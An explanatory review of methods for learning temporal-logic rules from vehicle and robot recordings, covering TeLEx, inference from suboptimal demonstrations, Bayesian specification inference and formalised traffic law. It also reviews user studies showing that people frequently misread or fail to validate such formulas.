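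Jha and colleagues' formal goal is to learn an ε-tight rule, which fits all the runs but would fail on at least one after some change of at most ε in its numbers. Not every limit in the rule has to be tight. A rule that limits both speed and torque qualifies if its speed limit is tight, even if its torque limit is far too high. The tightness score handles this case better because it takes the smaller of the two limits' scores, which rewards tightening both.

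The smooth score also makes the search faster. In a test with up to 24 unknown thresholds, a method that followed the score's slope was 30 to 100 times as fast as one that did not. The slower method could not finish within an hour when there were more than 18 thresholds. In 2019 the team extended TeLEx to learn the structure of the formula as well.

### Five rules from 221 seconds on a real road

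Jha and colleagues also ran TeLEx on a recording of an instrumented Lincoln MKZ on El Camino Real, a major road in the San Francisco Bay Area. The online school Udacity had published the data for a self-driving challenge. The log lasts 221 seconds and has 13,205 samples, with a mixture of turns and straight driving. In each template, the team chose the condition by hand and left one number for TeLEx to learn:

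| Whenever this holds | TeLEx learned that |
|---|---|
| steering angle at least 0.2 to either side | speed is at most 22.01 |
| torque at least 1.6 in either direction | speed is at most 23.64 |
| steering angle at least 0.06 | torque is at least −1.06 |
| steering angle at most −0.06 | torque is at most 1.25 |
| torque at most 0 | steering angle is at most 0.01 at some point within 0.12 seconds |

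These rules are much easier to read than the vessel formula, mostly because people designed them. The printed formulas give the length of the run as 2.2 × 10¹¹ and the deadline in the last rule as 1.2 × 10⁸, so time must be in nanoseconds. The paper doesn't give a unit for speed, so 22.01 could mean taking a bend at about 79 km/h if it is in metres per second, or about 35 km/h if it is in miles per hour.

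The speed limit of 22.01 is within 0.005 of the highest speed the car reached while steering past 0.2. One moment in the recording therefore sets the limit, and a second drive that took a bend faster would raise it. Jha and colleagues learned the rules from a single drive, which they treated as acceptable throughout. They did not test the rules on another drive, and they report no error rate. The rules summarise the original drive accurately, but the experiment does not show how often a normal drive would break them.

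### What each number means to a reader

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, who tested how well people read such formulas, quote the following as a simple example from an earlier paper on boosted trees:

(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₃)

- φ₁ = G[470,491](z < 1.69)
- φ₂ = G[473,490](v_y ≥ 3.31)
- φ₃ = F[473,491](y < 10.54)

Compare φ₁ alone with the drone rule G(yaw change → roll change). Most people with a rough idea of how an aircraft turns can make something of the drone rule. The numbers in φ₁ raise further questions:

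| Number | Role in the formula | What a reader still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 470, 491 | start and end of the period | how long a time step is, and what the vehicle was doing at that point |
| 1.69 | upper limit for z | what z measures and in what unit, and whether 1.6 or 1.8 would separate the runs just as well |

This comparison makes the drone rule look somewhat better than it is, because the rule's thresholds are hidden in the features. But the limits in the STL formula are visible, so someone who knows the units can check them against a new run.

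The time limits are harder to defend. In the distance rule, the 2 seconds start when the car ahead brakes, so the limit has the same meaning in every run. The interval from 470 to 491 is counted from the start of the recording, so φ₁ would check a different part of the manoeuvre if the recorder had been switched on 30 steps later. Bombara's trees have the same weakness, because all their short formulas measure time from the start of the run. Users can supply other short formulas, and ones that measure time from an event such as braking would probably be much easier to interpret.

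Many of the printed digits are also meaningless. The simulated vessels have 61 readings over about 300 seconds, or roughly one every five seconds, so moving the start of φ₂ in the vessel formula from 14.2 to 11 seconds would not change which readings it covers. Another of Bombara's formulas requires something to happen within 0.05 seconds, a hundredth of the time between readings.

Grover and colleagues argue that STL itself is part of the problem because it describes gradual movement clumsily. If a robot moves steadily from 2 metres to 0.5 metres from a wall over three seconds, its distance after t seconds is 2 − 0.5t metres. Ordinary STL has to approximate this with a series of boxes, such as "between 1.5 and 2 metres during the first second", and each box adds four numbers. They note that methods without a template often produce such boxes, and propose learning an average path and the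 usual deviation from it instead. This seems sensible for smooth manoeuvres, but a hard limit on the gap to the car ahead is easier to state in STL.

Putting a formula into ordinary language can make it sound stronger than it is. Bombara summarises one part of a vessel formula as saying that normal vessels' y coordinate never goes below 24.2, so they don't approach the island. The formula only requires y to stay above 24.2 for about 199 seconds, starting between 4.5 and 16.6 seconds into the run. A vessel that kept clear of the island for the first 204 seconds and then headed straight for it would still satisfy that part of the formula.

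## Whether a learned rule states a habit, an aim or a requirement

The English version of a rule can also leave unclear what kind of claim the rule makes. Someone who reads that "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle" may conclude that the drone has always flown this way, that it was trying to, or that it ought to. The formula G(yaw change → roll change) is the same for all three readings, but each needs different evidence.

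| Reading | What it claims | What it assumes beyond the log |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | In the recorded flights, the drone rolled whenever it yawed. | Nothing, if the features are accurate |
| Aim | The controller's task included rolling whenever the drone yawed. | The controller was pursuing a task efficiently, and would have flown differently without this rule |
| Requirement | The drone ought to roll whenever it yaws. | Somebody has a good reason, or the authority, to demand it |

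A log is direct evidence only of a habit, and only for the recorded flights. An engineer who expects the same habit on the next flight must assume that the conditions and the controller will be similar. If one car drives through a red light, the rule that cars stop at red lights is false as a statement of habit, but cars are still required to stop.

### Why a detour is evidence of an aim

People usually avoid needless effort, so a detour suggests that something required it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) base a learning method on this idea in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*. They assume that a demonstrator minimises some quantity, such as path length, while obeying an unknown formula. The tightness approach makes no such assumption and treats a detour like any other stretch of the path.

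Suppose a robot has to reach a point 8 metres to the east. It first goes to a spot 4 metres east and 3 metres north of its start, then to its destination. Each leg is 5 metres, so the robot travels 10 metres instead of 8. If its task had no other conditions, it wasted 2 metres. The rule F storeroom, "the robot visits the storeroom at some point", explains the detour if the storeroom's southern edge runs through that spot.

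How much the detour proves depends on how careful the demonstrator is. Chou and colleagues assume a limit δ on wasted cost:

cost of the demonstration ≤ (1 + δ) × cost of the cheapest permitted path

Any path shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ is therefore shorter than every permitted path, so it must break the rule. With δ = 0.2, the cutoff is 10/1.2, or about 8.3 metres, and the direct path is shorter than this, so it becomes a negative example. With δ = 0.3, the cutoff falls to about 7.7 metres. The direct path is no longer below it, so the detour could be carelessness.

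This is how cheaper paths that nobody took supply the missing negative evidence. The algorithms of Roy and colleagues also invent negative traces, but have no grounds for thinking that the vehicle had to avoid them. Here the assumption about cost provides the grounds. The search goes as follows:

1. A solver proposes a formula that fits the demonstrations, starting with short ones, and places the regions that it mentions.
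2. A planner looks for a path that satisfies the proposed formula, respects known limits such as the robot's dynamics, and costs less than the cutoff.
3. If the planner finds one, the proposal permits something that the true rule forbids. The path becomes a negative example, and the solver tries again.
4. If the planner finds none for any demonstration, the search returns the proposal.

The last step is safe only if the planner never misses a path. For complicated dynamics, Chou and colleagues use a faster planner without this guarantee, so the method can accept a rule that is too loose.

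To place the regions, the solver uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether a solution is locally the best under its constraints. Leaving aside the equations of motion, write each constraint as gₖ ≤ 0. The conditions require numbers λₖ ≥ 0 such that

∇cost + Σ λₖ∇gₖ = 0 and λₖgₖ = 0 for every k

The first equation means that, to first order, no small change to the path can lower the cost without violating a constraint. The second means that a constraint can affect the path only where the path touches the constraint's boundary. A shortest path across open floor has no bends, so the bend in the example needs a boundary, and the solver puts the storeroom's edge there. A long thin wall ending at the same spot would explain the bend just as well. A single path might therefore not be enough to distinguish a place the robot wants to visit from one it has to avoid.

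Running the planner takes time, so Chou and colleagues add a quicker test called spec-optimality. At the moments when the path touches a region's edge, it checks whether the rule would still hold and a more efficient path would open up if the robot had been on the other side. If so, the detour was pointless under that rule, and the solver discards the rule. For a path with detours to two regions, this eliminates F p₁ ∨ F p₂, which requires only one visit, but keeps F p₁ ∧ F p₂. The test considers only small changes to a path, so it can't determine whether the order of the visits matters. That requires the planner to find a more efficient path that visits the regions in the opposite order.

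### Coffee, a robot arm and a quadrotor

The team published its first experiments in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020). In one of them, a simulated robot had to fetch a mug, go to a coffee machine and then go to a goal, avoiding two obstacles. From one demonstration, the method learned that the mug comes before the coffee, but not that the coffee comes before the goal, because going to the goal first would not have been more efficient on that floor plan. On a second floor plan, going to the goal first would have been more efficient, but the robot still doubled back to the coffee machine. With both demonstrations, the method recovered the whole task.

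The next test used two human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm had to press a button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer. With δ at 0.7, the method recovered the correct order of these steps in three rounds of about 30 minutes each. Both demonstrations also passed through a hand-off area that had nothing to do with the task. The learned formula omits this habit because passing through the area did not raise the cost.

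The quadrotor test comes closest to the drone study. In four simulated flights, a quadrotor visited three regions around a building without hitting it:

F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ F p₃ ∧ G ¬p₄

Here p₁ to p₃ are the regions and p₄ is the building. In 44 minutes the method recovered this formula, the positions of all four boxes, and the trade-off between path length and angular acceleration in the flights. With only one flight, it returned a formula that swapped the building with one of the regions, which is a serious error. The boxes had no labels, and one flight did not establish which of them was the building. Two flights were enough to correct the error.

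These flights minimised the kind of cost function that the learner assumed, with weights inside the range it searched, so the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true. The same applies to a comparison with TeLEx, which fits thresholds tightly to successful runs. On a toy problem with one detour, Chou and colleagues' method recovered the region exactly, while TeLEx gave different tight answers in different attempts. But the demonstrator was minimising path length, which TeLEx could not make use of.

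Real drivers also care about comfort, noise and familiar roads. If the assumed cost leaves these out, the method has to explain a scenic detour by a place that the driver supposedly had to visit or avoid. To choose δ, Chou and colleagues suggest in the 2021 version recording the same task several times and fitting a Weibull distribution to the costs to estimate the lowest achievable one. They recommend erring towards a larger δ. This allows for random lapses, but a driver who makes the same unnecessary detour every time would look nearly optimal, and the method would present that habit as an aim.

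### Weighing possible tasks by probability

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, need neither a cost nor a planner. They assume that a task has a particular form and calculate how probable each possible version is, given the runs. Their template joins three kinds of condition with "and":

- G τ: a condition τ always holds, such as keeping clear of a threat.
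- π → F ω: if a subtask applies (π), the vehicle completes it at some point (ω).
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if the first subtask applies, the vehicle does not complete the second before it.

People supply the features and the lists of possible conditions and subtasks, and the algorithm infers which of them belong to the task. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula given the runs is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the runs under that formula.

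The prior includes each candidate condition and subtask with probability 0.8. Shah and colleagues offer three priors for the order of subtasks. The first puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, so an engineer who uses it has already decided that the order matters. The second allows several separate chains, and the third allows branching trees.

The likelihood favours formulas with more conditions, provided that the runs satisfy them. A formula with N conditions has 2^N combinations of true and false conditions, which Shah and colleagues treat as equally likely. A run is therefore less likely to satisfy a longer formula by chance, so a run that does satisfy the formula gives it a weight proportional to 2^N. If every run satisfies both a 12-condition formula and a 9-condition one, each run favours the longer formula by a factor of 2³ = 8, and ten runs favour it by a factor of 2³⁰, or about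 a billion. When the team removed this weighting, simple and uninformative formulas did better.

This resembles the search for a tightest rule, except that one violation does not necessarily rule out a formula. Shah and colleagues set the penalty so that one violation would cancel the contribution of four runs that satisfy the formula. The method also takes runs labelled unacceptable as input. These runs provide little evidence about how long a formula should be, because nearly all combinations violate a long formula. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) uses the same template and handles unacceptable runs in the same way.

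In simulations where an agent could visit five places in any order, the most probable formula was the correct one after ten or more runs. This worked because the runs varied, so an order that occurred by chance in one run soon had a counterexample in another.

A test with real people, in which six participants set a dinner table 71 times, went less well. They had to put out the required pieces, keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl. With the prior that allows separate chains, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With the branching prior and all 71 runs, the most probable formula had one extra condition, that the fork comes before the spoon, which participants broke in only four runs.

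Nobody had asked for the fork to be placed first. This was a habit in most of the runs, and the likelihood does not distinguish habits from aims. A table setting with a fork but no spoon also satisfies the condition, so some of the 67 agreeing runs may not even reflect a habit. Shah and colleagues point out that such extra conditions restrict a robot unnecessarily but do not make it do the task wrong. This holds for setting a table, but an unnecessary condition on a vehicle could forbid a manoeuvre it needs in an emergency.

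Two related methods use more information. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also estimates the probability of each possible task, but uses a model of how the system responds to actions, which helps to separate what the demonstrator achieved from what would have happened anyway. *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations* (Kim, Muise and colleagues, 2019) looks for formulas that describe how two sets of plans differ, whereas earlier work mostly summarised one set. A contrast leaves out anything that both sets share, including physical necessities, but it can still pick up a difference in habit.

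### Traffic law and traffic custom

A correctly inferred aim is not necessarily a requirement. A good learner could infer a getaway driver's aims from a few trips, but those aims are not a standard for how people should drive. Labels give better evidence of a requirement, because a person who labels a run unacceptable is applying a standard. Shah and colleagues learned a formula from simulated air-combat exercises in which a mission commander had judged whether the pilots achieved their objectives. That formula approximates the commander's standard, which may or may not be a good one.

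Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, started from the law instead. They took German traffic regulations for dual carriageways and wrote some of them in LTL. For each rule they separated the situation in which it applies from the behaviour it demands, then looked for exceptions elsewhere in the regulations and added these to the first part. Every rule has the form

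G(situation → required behaviour)

The ban on passing on the right does not apply in dense traffic, in an acceleration lane, where lanes diverge, or in a built-up area unless the road is a motorway. A miner could find the full rule only if it had features for each exception and enough recordings of drivers using them.

The law leaves many numbers unspecified. Drivers may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, which the courts have interpreted as at least 10 km/h faster for trucks. Esterle and colleagues adopted the same figure for cars. They found no legal value for dense traffic that a vehicle could use, so they defined it in their tests as at least eight other vehicles within 20 metres. The law is also not entirely consistent. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers must let each other merge alternately. The regulations do not make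 the second rule an exception to the first.

Esterle and colleagues then turned the formulas into monitors and ran them on recorded traffic from a merging road in Germany and another in China:

| Rule | Measure | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | share of time in violation | about 8% | about 4% |
| Change lanes only at a safe distance from the vehicle behind | share of lane changes in violation | roughly 25% | roughly 25% |
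| Merge alternately where a lane ends | share of vehicles in violation | about 1% | more than 2% |

The Chinese drivers were not obliged to follow German law. The distance figures also depend on an assumed reaction time of one second, which partly explains why Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study. They used the recordings to correct and refine their features, because they reasonably thought a violation rate near 100 per cent would probably mean an error in the formula. Human behaviour therefore had some influence even on this version of the law.

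A miner run on the same traffic would learn the custom. If it treated all the drives as acceptable and had to fit every one, it could not return the lane-change rule, because about a quarter of the lane changes break that rule. If it could adjust the distance in the rule, it would reduce the distance until the most reckless lane change in the recording passed. A miner that tolerates errors in 5 per cent of drives could keep the zip rule, but only because most drivers happen to obey it. It could just as easily keep a local custom that no law requires, or even one that the law forbids.

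### The yaw rule under each reading

Roy and colleagues present the yaw rule as a description of the drone's behaviour. They do not claim that it was an aim or that it should be a requirement, so the rest of this argument goes beyond their paper.

The rule is well supported as a description of the drone's habit in the recorded flights, as long as enough of them contain turns. The cause of the habit may be aerodynamics for a fixed-wing drone, or the controller for a multirotor such as a quadcopter.

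Neither explanation makes the rule an aim. A fixed-wing aircraft that turns with its rudder alone tends to skid sideways and waste energy. If banking is the way to turn that uses the least energy, a controller that minimises energy will bank even if its task includes no rule about roll. Chou and colleagues' method would then not need to add one. A multirotor that kept banking when a level turn used less energy would be better evidence of an aim. The drone's controllers had learned by trial and error, so they were presumably maximising some reward, but nobody can carry out this test without knowing what that reward was.

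The yaw rule would also make a poor safety requirement. A multirotor that hovers and turns to point its camera breaks the rule without causing harm. A fixed-wing aircraft landing in a crosswind may approach with its nose turned partly into the wind, then straighten with the rudder just before touchdown, keeping its wings level. The rule would forbid this and require a roll close to the ground. Yet it would allow a drone to flip upside down at every turn, because "roll change" puts no limit on the size of the roll.

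A limit on the roll angle would be a more plausible requirement, but it should be based on how far the aircraft can safely roll. The largest roll in the log might be far below that angle or already above it.

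## How well people read temporal-logic rules

An engineer who considers the yaw rule, G(yaw change → roll change), as a safety requirement should notice that it lets a drone flip upside down at every turn. Knowing what G and → mean is not enough for that. Understanding a rule can involve four different abilities:

- paraphrasing it, for example by putting the yaw rule into English
- judging whether one recorded flight satisfies it
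- predicting which other flights it permits
- validating it, which means deciding whether every flight it permits is acceptable

Papers that call temporal logic interpretable seldom make clear which ability they mean. Siu and colleagues searched for work from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable", and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research for the claim, and none tested it on anyone but the authors. In November 2026, Roy and Huang still listed a study with human users as future work for their learning method.

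### Describing formulas and judging traces

Most of the evidence on the first two abilities comes from a group at Brown University. Two of its members saw a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This prompted *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2023), in which 90 students wrote LTL questions for one another so that the group could find out what confused them. The group then gave the most revealing questions to two later classes and to researchers who already knew LTL. The formulas were short and mostly described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

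In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), Greenman, Prasad and colleagues repeated the exercise for LTLf and also tested embedded-systems students on ordinary LTL before and after their first lecture on it. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Judging a trace | Describing a formula in English | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
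| 2023 study: 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 2023 study: 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 2023 study: 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 2024 study: 22 students on an LTLf course | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 2024 study: 18 students on the same course a year later | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 2024 study: 24 respondents from an LTLf research symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 2024 study: 31 embedded-systems students before the lecture | 27% | 48% | 66% |
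| 2024 study: 24 embedded-systems students after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The trace figures for 2023 include only answers that the researchers classified as a particular misreading, so the true error rates may be higher. The groups also answered different questions, so comparing rows is risky.

Writing a formula was the hardest task in every row. This favors specification mining, because the algorithm writes the formulas and people only have to read them. But people trained in the logic still wrongly described about one in five of the formulas they read, and the embedded-systems students wrongly described nearly half before their lecture.

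Judging whether a trace satisfies a formula looks much easier, partly because people can get a yes-or-no question right by guessing. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 data and found that people were better at recognising when a trace satisfies a formula than when it violates one. In one group, people were not significantly more often right than wrong about violations, which are the cases where errors matter most to someone checking a vehicle's log.

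### Two misreadings of the drone rules

The operator U ("until") caused the most trouble in the 2023 study. Many people thought "p until q" is true if p holds forever, although U requires q to happen. Half of the 57 logic students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud. Someone who misread the delivery robot's rule, G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)), in this way would think the robot could keep a parcel forever, as long as it never picked up another one.

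The drone rules do not contain U, but other misreadings from the two studies could also apply to them. Some people apply the right side of an implication to the next step instead of the current one. Greenman and colleagues found this mistake in five English descriptions, and 13 people made a similar mistake when writing formulas. Someone making this mistake would read the yaw rule as "whenever the yaw changes, the roll changes one step later".

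The invented six-step flight from the first section satisfies the yaw rule. Someone who thinks the roll must come one step after the yaw change would reject it, because the yaw changes at step 5 and there is no roll at step 6. They would also accept a flight that yaws at step 2 and rolls only at step 3, which breaks the rule.

Another common mistake is to leave out an "eventually" or wrongly add one. In the 2024 study, Greenman and colleagues counted 18 descriptions of finite-trace formulas with this mistake, including five from the symposium group. Without its F, the glide rule (F glide) → (G glide) becomes glide → G glide, or "if the drone is gliding at the start, it glides throughout". A reader who made this mistake would miss the published rule's ban on climbing under power and then gliding home. The mistake is easy to make because in casual English, "if the drone glides, it always glides"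 could mean either version.

The 2023 questions included formulas very close to both drone rules. In one question, people had to judge whether a trace satisfies "always (red → green)", and in another they had to describe "(eventually red) → (always blue)". But the paper's tables count errors by type of misreading rather than by question, so they do not show how many people got these two wrong.

Finite traces add misreadings of their own. The formula

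G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

looks like a description of a blinking light. On a finite trace, though, every step with a red light requires another red light two steps later, and at some point the trace ends. The only finite traces that satisfy the formula have no red light at all. Seven answers in the 2024 study overlooked this, and one explained that the trace needs at least three states. Someone who learned LTL from a textbook on infinite sequences could read a mined rule in the same way and take a ban for a pattern.

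Meaningful feature names may also introduce errors. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others on people trained in Z, another formal specification language. When a specification referred to real things, the participants reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. A pilot might likewise assume that the yaw rule allows some delay in a roll when it doesn't.

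### Deciding whether everything a rule permits is acceptable

A safety engineer needs the fourth ability, validation, and here the results are much worse. Siu and colleagues tested it with 62 adults and a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a starting position and an STL specification that limited the blue team's plans, and chose one of three answers:

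- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

The participants had practised with feedback beforehand and were paid for each correct answer. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45 per cent), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could expect to score about 50 per cent.

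Participants gave mostly correct answers on valid specifications but mostly wrong answers on specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. This habit is particularly bad for safety work because a validator's job is to find plans that lose.

Experience with formal methods helped a little, with a correlation of 0.28 between self-reported familiarity and score. However, the 13 participants who knew formal methods well were highly confident, and they were as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

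Participants saw each specification as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the main obstacle, because the English version had none. The complexity of the specification also made no significant difference, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complicated ones.

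These numbers do not transfer directly to engineers at work. The participants were new to the game and did not know how often its specifications were valid, whereas an engineer would know the vehicle and have more to lose from a mistake. Siu and colleagues make this point and treat the results as a reason to stop making broad claims of interpretability, not as an estimate of how well professionals would do.

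### Making people construct example runs

One plausible remedy is to have people work through examples before they answer. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* with 55 participants and a similar game, in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red one. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants first had to draw paths for the blue player that satisfied the specification. They had to draw three winning paths before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, a monitor checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

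| Condition | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Participants scored 65 per cent overall, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken and had little or no benefit. However, with groups of about 15 people, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, and participants had only one session.

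The paths also provide evidence of how well people manage the third ability, predicting what a rule permits. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the paths broke the specification, even though people were told to submit only paths that satisfied it and such a path always existed. Some people missed a deadline by one step, others ignored whole parts of the specification, and a few submitted very short paths to get on with the task. With feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 paths.

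Participants who drew correct paths did not always reach the correct verdict either. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. This makes sense, because a specification that permits three winning paths may also permit a fourth that loses. One participant looked for loopholes in a better way, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. This strategy would quickly expose the loophole in the yaw rule.

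It is tempting to conclude that people improved from 45 per cent in 2023 to 65 per cent in 2024, but the tests were too different:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |
| Problems per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in each specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |

The average score was 12 points above random guessing in the earlier study and 15 points above it in the later one. In the earlier study, people who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit, which could not happen in the later study. The later specifications were longer, which should have made them harder. But Hurley and colleagues excluded eight participants who had given up, half of them from the control group, and this probably raised the scores. They also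 excluded four people who had been asked to think aloud.

The bias towards accepting bad specifications did not clearly reappear in the later study, where whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. The bias may depend on the design of the test, although it also appeared in the data on judging traces.

### Where people did better

People without training in logic can do well when the language is restricted enough. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a search tool for videos of a simulated car on a multi-lane highway. The user chooses a start, an end and possibly a constraint from drop-down menus. For example, a user might search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The program translates the query into an LTLf formula, which the user never sees, and finds matching clips.

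Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, the participants matched queries with video clips and with English descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent of them answered correctly. Nearly all the errors came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of it, or from misunderstanding or ignoring the constraint. The constraint is the temporal part of the query, which governs what happens between the start and the end.

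People did well at paraphrasing and at judging single clips, but the test did not require them to consider every clip that a query could match. In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to find the event that made a faulty driving program change its behaviour. Amitai and colleagues report that the eight who used a search tool to ask their own questions did better than the five who watched preselected clips, but this is weak evidence because the groups were so small.

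Another approach is to break a long formula into named parts. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the example of robots that must deliver item a first, and then items b and c in either order. As a single formula, this is

F(pick a ∧ F(place a ∧ F(pick b ∧ F place b) ∧ F(pick c ∧ F place c)))

Their hierarchical version has a short formula at the top and one for each delivery below it:

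- F(A ∧ F B ∧ F C)
- A = F(pick a ∧ F place a)
- B = F(pick b ∧ F place b)
- C = F(pick c ∧ F place c)

People in the user study found complex tasks easier to understand in this form. In the hierarchical language, A becomes true only when the delivery is complete. If a reader instead replaces A, B and C with their formulas and applies the ordinary LTLf rules, the combined formula allows the three deliveries in any order, because F(pick a ∧ F place a) is already true at step 1 if the delivery happens at any later time. A reader who doesn't know when A becomes true may find the formula easy and still misunderstand it.

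*HiBRIDGE* (2026), a robot study outside temporal logic, also suggests that people can like an explanation without learning from it. Participants watched clips of a robot with explanations of its decisions. When they saw hierarchical and flat explanations side by side, they chose the hierarchical ones significantly more often, but neither kind helped them predict the robot's decisions better than no explanation. The participants who preferred English to formulas in the capture-the-flag experiment showed the same gap between preference and performance.

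### Are short mined rules easier?

Supporters of mined rules can reasonably object that the poor validation results concern a different kind of formula and a much harder task. They can point out that nobody would offer a 49-symbol formula as a simple explanation. The yaw rule has only four symbols, not counting brackets, and no numbers, and it doesn't require readers to reason about a map full of opponents.

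The objection is partly right. The two capture-the-flag studies found no significant effect of complexity, but every specification they used had at least 17 symbols, so they provide little evidence about how people would cope with four symbols. The good results for simple video queries also suggest that people can handle short, familiar patterns.

The Brown studies are harder to dismiss, because many of their formulas were about as short as the drone rules. People who knew the logic still misdescribed 15 to 24 per cent of the formulas. People can therefore misread even short rules, although both drone rules avoid some of the worst sources of error because they don't use X or U.

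A short rule usually permits so much that the answer to a validation question is obvious. The yaw rule allows a drone to fly straight into the ground, so no one should accept it as a complete safety specification. An engineer has to combine many rules to get closer to one. Joining just the four published drone rules with "and" gives a formula of 22 symbols, which is already in the range where people did badly. The engineer could read the rules one at a time, but would still have to work out what they permit together.

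Researchers could test the objection directly without much difficulty by taking rules of size four or five from a real log and asking people to paraphrase them, judge traces, draw permitted runs and find an unacceptable one. Until someone does this, the drone rules can fairly be called "readable" in the sense that they are short, but we can only guess how well engineers understand them.

### Explanations, training and translation

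Showing when a rule matters during a run can help readers. *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (Brindise and Langbort, 2023) gives each rule a status at each time step: active, satisfied, inactive or violated. An "if A then B" condition is inactive when A is false. On the six-step flight, the condition inside the yaw rule is satisfied at steps 2 and 5 and inactive at the other four, so a reader can see that only two steps test the rule.

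Their larger example is an invented self-driving car that changes lanes to the left and slows down on three trips. The traces have 54 possible features and 90 steps, and there are 21 rules to consider. By listing only the conditions satisfied around the moment of the lane change, the method gives a different explanation for each trip:

- The car was low on fuel and preparing to turn left towards a gas station.
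- It had entered a construction zone and had to merge.
- Another vehicle had dangerously reduced the following distance.

The method works less well for the glide rule. Under the method's definitions, (F glide) → (G glide) is satisfied at step 1 of an all-gliding flight and inactive from step 2 on, although the drone has to keep gliding until the end. Brindise and Langbort call the output for a similar rule "less intuitive" and recommend looking at the parts of the formula separately. G glide alone is active at every step, as a reader would expect. Brindise and Langbort demonstrate the method on examples but don't measure whether it helps readers, though a benefit is plausible.

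Training is another option. Greenman and colleagues built an interactive website, the LTL Tutor, from their catalogue of misreadings. Some errors seem to go away with practice. Beginners often think that XX p requires p at both of the next two steps, but it requires p only at the second. Experienced users rarely make this mistake. After one lecture, the embedded-systems students' error rate in describing formulas fell from 48 to 39 per cent, even though the second test was harder. Still, the symposium group got a fifth of its descriptions wrong, and in the Z experiments, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

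Validation probably needs a different kind of practice. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally. They also propose software that automatically shows people edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the specification. A program could show an engineer a flight in which the drone rolls upside down during a turn, and point out that the yaw rule allows it. The engineer would then only have to decide whether that flight is acceptable, which is much easier than imagining it.

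Translation into English helps people who cannot read the symbols, but even a correct translation does not make a rule easy to validate, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed. Translations are also often wrong or vague, and even the person who mined a rule can mistranslate it. Roy's English version of the drone's target rule does not match the formula, and a reader who saw only the English could not tell.

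Large language models can quickly translate formulas into English, but much of the research concerns translating English into formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses language models for this and treats checking by non-experts as a central difficulty. The models must also explain which part of the English requirement corresponds to which part of the formula, and the paper discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Both aids would suit rules mined from logs, but a model that mistranslates a rule could repeat the mistake in its explanation.

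A safer check is to have a second program translate the English back into a formula without access to the original formula. Software can then test whether the two formulas are equivalent and, if not, produce a trace that satisfies only one of them. This works only if the English is precise enough to have one meaning. When Amitai and colleagues let people write queries freely in early trials, some people wrote requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which no formal system could use.

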